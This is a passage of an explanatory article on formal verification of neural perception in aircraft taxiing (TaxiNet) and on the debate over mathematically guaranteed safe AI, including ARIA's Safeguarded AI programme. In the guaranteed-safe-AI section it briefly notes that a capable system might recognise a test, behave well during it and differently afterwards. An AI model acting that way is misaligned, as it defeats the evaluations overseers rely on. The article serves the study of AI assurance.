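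As in the verification competition's cGAN benchmark, they joined a simplified generator to the network under test. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is few enough for reachability analysis. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 × 128) and bounded the steering angle in each. They then worked backwards from the runway's edges to find the cells from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

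A proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided that its initial heading error is reasonably small. It also shows that if this error is below 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The 4,000 simulator runs could not have established either result, because they covered only some starting states and lasted only 30 seconds.

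The proof allows any value of z at every step, without assuming that successive images are independent. It therefore covers the same misleading image appearing a hundred times in a row. It also covers sequences that no camera would record, which can make a safe system impossible to verify.

The analysis was inconclusive for some cells near the runway's edge. Katz and colleagues think an aircraft there probably can't turn back in time, but an inconclusive cell may also be safe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives an example of this with a car that brakes for an obstacle. An earlier method had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided. The paper's method proved all but one of those 3,868 safe, using 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time.

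### Why this is a proof about the generator

If G is the generator, C a cell and Y the range of steering angles computed for it, the proof relies on statements of this form:

$$\forall\,(p,\theta) \in C,\; \forall\, z \in Z:\;\; \text{steering}\big(G(p,\theta,z)\big) \in Y$$

The formula does not include the camera. The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of possible images. A real image will almost never lie exactly on that surface, and the theorem does not cover images off it, where the network might respond differently. Applying the result to an aircraft requires another assumption, which belongs to φ, that TaxiNet steers about the same way for each real image as for some generated image of the same position.

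Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The measure was good at comparing generators, and it exposed one that had learned to draw only the gaps between centreline dashes. But it uses the generator's training images, so it cannot reveal conditions missing from them. Those images came from a stretch starting about 300 m along the runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The same proof could succeed for a network that always steers the aircraft off the runway at an intersection or when the aircraft's shadow appears.

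The researchers also narrowed the range of z from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification attempt, because the generator produced strange images near the limits. The change was reasonable and hardly affected their distance measure. But it altered φ after they had seen a result, so a reviewer should ask whether it also excluded any realistic images.

*SAVER* (2024) shows how much the choice of images matters. Its test uses the same stretch of runway as Katz and colleagues but adds random noise to every pixel. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline with a 10° heading error and travels 100 m at 5 m/s, which takes 20 seconds, compared with 16 in the proof. The test uses 381 samples, enough to estimate a probability to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence. The aircraft did not meet the target of getting within 1 m of the centreline with at least 90% probability. The proof covers neither noisy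 images nor this exact distance, so this result doesn't contradict it, but someone who had read only the proof would probably have expected a better one.

Better generators can narrow the gap. Akinwande and colleagues built one whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. A version with 50,000 parameters reproduced new taxiing images more accurately than the 232,000-parameter generator from the 2021 study. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof, and they acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that their model matches the camera it replaces. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), which studies aircraft landing, uses a mathematical model of the camera instead of a learned one. This kind of model is better suited to representing runway edges than shadows or rain.

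### Error rates in place of the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues removed both the camera and the network from the model and used a table of the network's mistakes instead. They divided positions into five bands and headings into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
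| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network read its heading as "left" in 2,139 of 7,035 images, or 30%. The model checker PRISM treats each reading as a random draw with the measured frequencies and calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, which takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

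The published rates are simple enough to work through one failure by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With all the possible misreadings taken into account, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.266. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. The probability that the controller turns right again is 0.037, and in this model a second right turn exceeds the 35° limit. The probability of failing this way in the first two decisions is:

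$$0.266 \times 0.037 \approx 0.0098$$

This is about one in 100. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that the misreadings are independent, although both images show the same pavement in the same light. The probability is 0.037, nearly four times higher, if the conditions that cause the second misreading always cause the first as well, and zero if no conditions cause both. The table of mistakes cannot show which is closer to the truth. Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly that they assume their images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes.

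They also added a run-time guard. Its rules describe internal values of the network that had accompanied large errors on other images. If an image triggers a rule, the camera takes another picture, and after ten rejected pictures in a row the system aborts. The guard accepts 82.1% of the images, and the network is more accurate on those. With the new error rates, the probability of the two wrong turns drops from 0.0098 to 0.0043.

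The model probably underestimates how often the system aborts, because it treats rejections as independent. Under that assumption, ten rejections have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, about one in 30 million. But a shadow that causes one rejection will probably still be there when the camera takes the next picture. If rejections depended only on lasting conditions like this, the system would abort about 18% of the time.

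### Bright and dark images

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's images by brightness and made a separate table of mistakes for each group. TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability of failure over 40 steps, assuming that the aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight at least 90% of the time:

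| Light | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure applies to an aircraft whose surroundings switch at random between bright and dark at every step. It would be ten times too high for an airport that allowed the system only in bright light, and little more than half the correct value in the dark.

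The poor results in the dark agree with the early-morning failures in the simulator. But splitting by brightness can't reveal the shadow problem, because images with strong shadows are bright, and their results are averaged with those of all the other bright images. Watson and colleagues could have added a third group for images with shadows, but only if they had already known that shadows mattered.

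### Prediction sets and a shield

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tried to make the loop safer while it runs, using a small simulated robot on a taxiway in place of an aircraft. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible combinations of position and heading, which contains the true combination with a chosen probability. A shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every member of the set.

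Suppose the set contains "left of the line" and "far left", both with the robot pointing left. A right turn is safe in both cases, so the shield allows it. If the set contains "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right", no action is safe in both, so the robot is stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues set the probability at 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher values produced larger sets, so the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. It was more likely to complete its run at 95% than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single answer, but less likely at 99% and 99.5% because it got stuck so often. Stopping is usually safe at taxiing speed, but an aircraft can't wait long on a runway that others need, so someone would have to take over.

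The shield changes where the robot goes, which can invalidate the calibration. Scarbro and colleagues suggest recalibrating with the shield switched on, but leave this and a guarantee for complete runs to future work. Their estimates for complete runs use a table of mistakes and PRISM, and so rely on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent.

### Comparing the results

| Method | Images covered | Successive images | Failures outside its scope |
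|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator search | Those that X-Plane draws in the sampled conditions | Related as in the simulator, so shadows persist | Conditions that the search never tried |
| Proof with a generator | Those that the generator can draw | Any sequence | Anything missing from the generator's training images |
| Measured error rates | Boeing's images, reduced to frequencies | Independent | Repeated errors with a common cause |
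| Prediction sets with a shield | Those that resemble the calibration images | Independent in the estimates for complete runs | New kinds of image |

In the simulator search, the aircraft failed in nearly half the runs, while the proof showed that it never leaves the runway from most starting states. Both results can be right, because the proof used a different network, a short stretch of runway and a looser requirement. Their apparent conflict is a good reason not to summarise either result as "TaxiNet is safe" or "TaxiNet is unsafe".

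Nobody would have found the shadow problem with the generator or the error rates alone, since neither includes the time of day. But random runs can miss a rare sequence of bad images that the proof would have covered, and they didn't give the exact probability for a chosen starting state, which PRISM can calculate.

Engineers can also leave out images and assume a limit on the network's error, sometimes called a perception contract. Lin and colleagues did this in their Hamilton-Jacobi analysis of runway guidance, which accounts for the worst sequence of errors within the limits. But a real network can exceed the limits. The one that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied was wrong by 1.185 m and 7.86° on average, so it would often break a limit of 1 m. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract can't be used to measure how safe a system is when its components break it.

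### Building an assurance case

No single study would persuade a regulator. Safety engineers combine evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that divides a claim such as "the aircraft stays on the pavement" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For TaxiNet, the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The permitted conditions are written down, for example daylight and no runway intersections | Results of a simulator search |
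| The test images represent those conditions | Records of how engineers collected them |
| The network's errors stay within stated limits at a stated rate | Tests on new images, separately for each condition |
| With errors inside the limits, the aircraft stays on the pavement | A proof about the closed loop |
| If the limits are exceeded, the aircraft stops or alerts the pilot in time | Tests of the guard and the fallback |
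| The software on the aircraft gives the same results as the tested network | Checks on the actual hardware |

Arranging the evidence this way shows where a strong result can't make up for a weak one. For example, even a correct proof about the closed loop is of little use if the test images contain no shadows. The simulator search is most useful for the first two claims, which the other methods rely on without testing.

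Another problem is the reliability that aviation requires. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives the target for transport aircraft as no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. The best retrained network left the runway in 0.5% of 30-second runs, or about 0.6 times per hour of such runs. The comparison is harsh, because those runs started in difficult positions and leaving a runway at 5 m/s would probably not count as catastrophic. But testing alone could hardly demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, which would take about three billion hours without a failure. A safety case for a severe hazard therefore has to rely on independent sensors, a fallback or a pilot, and must show that these don't fail for the same reasons as the network.

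### European guidance and the joint standard

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. It describes this as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. Standards give guidance on how to demonstrate compliance, but most of those in force in 2020 barely addressed autonomy or uncertainty.

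Aviation authorities have since begun to fill this gap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, for the least autonomous applications. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a more recent EASA concept paper, *Guidance for safety-related artificial intelligence applications*, and dates it June 2026. A concept paper sets out what EASA expects from applicants but is not legally binding.

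Flaherty's *Getting to trust AI* describes the development process behind this approach. Conventional aircraft software follows a V shape, with design stages down one side and matching tests up the other. Machine learning adds a second V, making a W. Engineers must show that they have enough data of the right kind, verify both the training process and the finished model, and test the model on data it has not seen. They then check that the version running on aircraft hardware keeps the trained model's properties. Hardware can also be a problem, because makers of graphics processors keep many details secret. Flaherty reports that current advice favours programmable chips whose code is easier to trace.

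Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set out to write a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that use machine learning. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft in early 2025.

According to the 2026 landing study, engineers often assure a neural network only by evaluating it on held-out data. The study proposes adding a monitor that examines the features the network computes internally and flags images outside the network's scope. The monitor might detect an unfamiliar shadow that the test set did not include, though engineers would have to measure how reliably it does so.

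The W-shaped process also requires the network to stay fixed after training. Flaherty expects this to keep systems that keep learning in service out of certified aircraft. A manufacturer can still retrain a network on the ground, but the result is a new network. The network that Fremont and colleagues retrained for the runway intersection did better there but worse elsewhere, so a regulator could not accept such a repair based only on tests at the intersection.

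## The dispute over guarantees for the physical world

Taxiing an aircraft along a painted line is a narrow task, and engineers can list most of the factors that affect it. Some researchers want strong guarantees for far more capable AI systems, including ones that run laboratories or help in people's homes. Others think such guarantees will remain unattainable, however good AI becomes at writing proofs.

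### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Russell, Tegmark, Seshia and Wing are among its 17 authors. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world outside it.
- A **safety specification** sets out which effects are acceptable.
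- A **verifier** produces evidence, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

This has the same "if φ, then ψ" form as before, but both φ and ψ cover more. "Brake at 1 m/s² or more" restricts the crossing robot's output, while "nobody gets hurt" restricts what happens afterwards, so φ has to cover every way the robot could hurt someone.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a full proof is the special case where the bound is zero. They want level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered. World models have their own scale, on which a trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully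 audited is at level 3, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics is at level 4.

Proponents of guarantees don't think testing alone can support one for very capable systems. A system that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, and powerful AI will create situations that no test included. They draw a parallel with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

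### Letting AI write the proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made a more radical case. Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of candidates, but checking one is easy. A 40-step proof with two choices at each step has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. If an AI system works out how to split the proof into two 20-step halves, it has to search only 2 × 2²⁰ candidates, about two million. Checking the proof takes no such insight, and one checker for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python.

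People therefore don't have to trust the AI system that finds the proof. In this plan, AI writes the program and its proof, people decide on the specification with AI's help, and AI never writes the checker. Secure hardware would require a valid proof before a machine could act, for example before a drone could take off or a DNA synthesiser could run.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs in use will not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of such networks too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn the task, and other AI tools would convert what it learned into ordinary code. Tegmark describes a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and a proof showed that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data.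 Unlike "person on the crossing", addition has an exact definition.

They also argue that this is the only path to controllable AI of human level or beyond. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it.

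The argument works fairly well for a computer with finitely many states and exact rules, but it is weaker for a robot. Without the axiom that the brakes deliver 1 m/s², nobody can prove that the crossing robot stops, because the remaining axioms also describe robots with no brakes. The lack of a proof doesn't mean the real robot has a flaw. Nor does a proof that uses the axiom guarantee that the robot will stop on wet leaves, where the brakes may deliver less than 1 m/s².

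### Proofs about symbols and proofs about matter

This gap between axioms and objects is the first of five objections in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail, but the proof did not cover parachutes, dust or a faulty transistor. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40% if nothing else changed.

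Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, also doubts that any "digital twin" can match the real world as exactly as the name suggests. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), went further and warned that a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories.

Goertzel's worry seems the least serious. Omohundro points out in a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that known physics covers everything at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification can require the system to stay within conditions where the theory is known to be accurate.

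But knowing the fundamental laws doesn't give an engineer a model of a street. Another commenter objects that nobody could predict from quantum theory alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead measure how materials behave, use a different approximation for each problem and add generous margins. To model braking, for example, they measure the friction between a rubber tyre and wet leaves, even though it follows in principle from known physics.

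Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't answer Dickson's complaint about the strength of the guarantee, which can be no stronger than the beliefs behind it.

The dispute is partly about the word "guarantee". Dickson takes the proposals to promise a failure rate of zero. Tegmark and Omohundro's writing does suggest this, but the definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. The example of bridges supports both Dickson's view and Dalrymple's. Structural models made bridges much safer, but Dickson notes that these models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail and do not prove that it will stand.

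### How much detail a world model needs

Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced such simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

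The third objection is that even a perfect model needs accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data and allowing conservatively for what remains unknown. Dickson replies that a footnote does not solve the problem and that starting data are often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

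A conservative model can avoid much of this detail. It includes everything a person might do without predicting what they will do, so it needs no theory of the human mind. The proof must then hold for every action in the model. Suppose the crossing robot must stop before anyone ahead could reach it, and the model's only assumption about people is that they move at up to 3 m/s in any direction. At 2 m/s, the robot takes up to 2.1 s to stop and travels up to 2.2 m. In that time, a person running towards it covers 6.3 m. The robot may therefore drive at 2 m/s only if nobody is within 8.5 m ahead.

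Assuming the worst reduces performance. On a busy pavement, somebody is nearly always within 8.5 m of the robot. Slowing to 0.5 m/s reduces the clear space it needs to about 2 m, but each delivery then takes four times as long. Seshia, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, warned in 2016 that models this permissive would produce too many false alarms in city traffic. They suit tasks where slowing down or stopping does little harm. For a surgical robot or a drug that has to enter the body to work, assuming the worst often rules out acting at all.

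Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. That doesn't seem to follow. An AI system's knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can read. A harmful plan also has to work only once, so the planner needs an accurate model of only one route to harm, while the verifier needs a model that covers every route.

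### Allowing for a wrong model

A guarantee can include the chance that its own world model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof is correct relative to the model, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the specification holds for n steps with probability at least:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The crossing robot takes ten steps a second, so the exponent grows quickly:

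| Operating time | Steps | Guarantee if ε = 10⁻⁶ | Guarantee if ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 99.7% | 99.99997% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 96.5% | 99.9996% |
| 1 year at 8 hours a day | 105 million | Practically 0 | 99.0% |

The bound is pessimistic, because many errors in a model are harmless. A bigger problem is that the formula expresses doubt about the model as a number, ε, which engineers then have to estimate with the statistical methods that the proposal was meant to improve on. Showing from samples that ε is at most 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 30 billion independent steps without an error, or 95 years of continuous driving. A large fleet could do that much driving in a few weeks, but its steps would be neither independent nor typical of other streets.

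Run-time monitoring helps here. The 2024 proposal describes a driverless car with two specifications, the fuller of which applies in the scenarios that its designers modelled. When a monitor detects that the car has left those scenarios, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller core of safety requirements under weaker assumptions. This works only for assumptions that the car can check in time, so cases where the car fails to detect a pedestrian remain hard.

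### Harms that resist specification

One commenter on Dickson's post asks how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, when each message it sends may be ordinary. Proving that a program does what its designer wants is difficult but possible, whereas proving that it harms nothing else requires a list of every way the rest of the world could be harmed. Both sides in this example are software, whose exact behaviour a computer can reproduce, which is much less true of biology.

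Household robots raise the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". If the robot puts a mug of tea on a low table, whether this is harmful depends on how hot the tea is, whether a toddler is visiting and how far the toddler can reach. A rule against hot drinks below one metre would cover the tea but not the next hazard that nobody thought of, and a robot that optimises hard for its formal rules is good at finding the gaps between them.

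The reply is to seek narrower guarantees. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain listed pathogens, and an AI chip with a proof that it stops working outside a permitted area. A commenter accuses Dickson of attacking a straw man by demanding simulations of whole human bodies when the proposal was to check narrower questions like these. The accusation is partly fair, since checking an order against a list requires no biology. But the list would omit any virus that nobody has described yet, and new viruses are a large part of what worries people about AI and biology. Dickson's reading is also understandable, because Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that biochemical AI would release only designs "provably safe for humans".

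Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. Part of the argument is a proof that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone would not rule out verification in practice, since verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete and tools now solve most of the competition's queries.

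### Whether the machine matches the proof

Dickson's fifth objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the particular machine they bought. Even if a DNA synthesiser came with a flawless proof, the machine itself could have a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect. Taking it apart to check would be expensive and could create security risks, and someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything.

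Tegmark and Omohundro treat this as an engineering problem. They want sensors with proven accuracy and tamper-detecting hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when someone opens it. They list both as unsolved challenges, along with a method for bounding the error when engineers describe a physical device as a computation. The two sides largely agree on what still needs to be developed but disagree about how soon that can happen.

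### What cheaper proofs relieve

Dickson's remaining objection is about timing. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but argues that the hard work of modelling and specification comes first, and that AI may not transform that work until it far surpasses human experts. Omohundro expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026 and to "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The machine-written proofs for 123 software libraries confirm his prediction about proving. The rest of the dispute is about what else, besides a proof, is needed to make a machine safe.

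Seshia and colleagues divided the difficulty of verifying AI into five challenges, which makes it possible to say where cheap proofs help:

| Challenge | What cheap proofs relieve | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: modelling the surroundings | Engineers can afford richer models and work out their consequences faster | Whether the model matches the street |
| Specification: stating what the system should do | AI can find cases where two draft requirements disagree | Which of the two people want |
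| System model: describing a component that learns | Engineers can repeat a proof after each retraining, if the network is small enough | What the network's outputs mean |
| Computation: having fast enough tools | Much of the search for proofs | The hardest cases, and collecting realistic test data |
| Design: building systems that are correct from the start | AI can write a planner or shield together with its proof | Perception, which nobody can yet replace with verified code |

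AI helps most with computation and design, because a proof checker returns a result within seconds or hours, so an AI system can make a million attempts and keep the one that works. It helps least with environment and specification, where nearly all of Dickson's objections fall. For example, no program can check a model of wet leaves as it would a proof, because someone has to drive on the leaves.

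AI may still speed up modelling a great deal. It can write simulators, propose variables that people overlooked and choose the most informative measurements. Dickson's scepticism about this rested partly on the systems of 2024, and AI has since improved much faster than many enthusiasts expected. Better models would still need data from the places where the machine works, and collecting it in the physical world takes time.

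### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the proposal into practice since mid-2024, with Dalrymple as the first director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million.

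In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the money to its verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would probably develop the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA then made cybersecurity the first application and dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems, but let the first-phase projects finish.

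In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She took over from Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. She still lists physical systems such as power grids and medical devices as uses for the tools once they mature, but the programme ends in 2027, and she leaves open whether it will call for applications again that year.

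ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software gives. It did not conclude that physical guarantees are impossible. But the change does suggest that the programme's leaders think guarantees can arrive soonest in software, where Dickson also expected guarantees to work.

A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with industrial partners. This is groundwork for a world model and doesn't yet provide a guarantee for a working supply chain. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work that could matter for robots later, including active projects on certifying AI agents in the world and on certificates for systems with random behaviour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone,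 one of the newer cybersecurity projects, which aims to prove that the software serving language models to users computes what it should, despite the shortcuts that make it fast.

In her thesis, Ammann also accepts much of what the critics say. As proving gets easier, she writes, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is developing ways for people to examine both. The programme also funds work on Dickson's fifth problem, how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question.

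### How experts rank formal verification

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research, and 53 did. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much $10 million could achieve in two years. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. The top five were the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, three kinds of tests for dangerous behaviour or abilities, and monitoring of AI agents. Formal verification was not among them, and the experts generally preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theoretical work.

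The ranking is weak evidence against physical guarantees. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. The two-year limit disadvantages slow research, and the survey focused on language models. It also closed in March 2025, well before machine-written proofs became easy to produce.

A later agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI coding agents could make it practical on a large scale. It recommends such proofs for AI systems and their supporting computing infrastructure, and it focuses on agents that exploit software vulnerabilities rather than on robots that make errors in the physical world.
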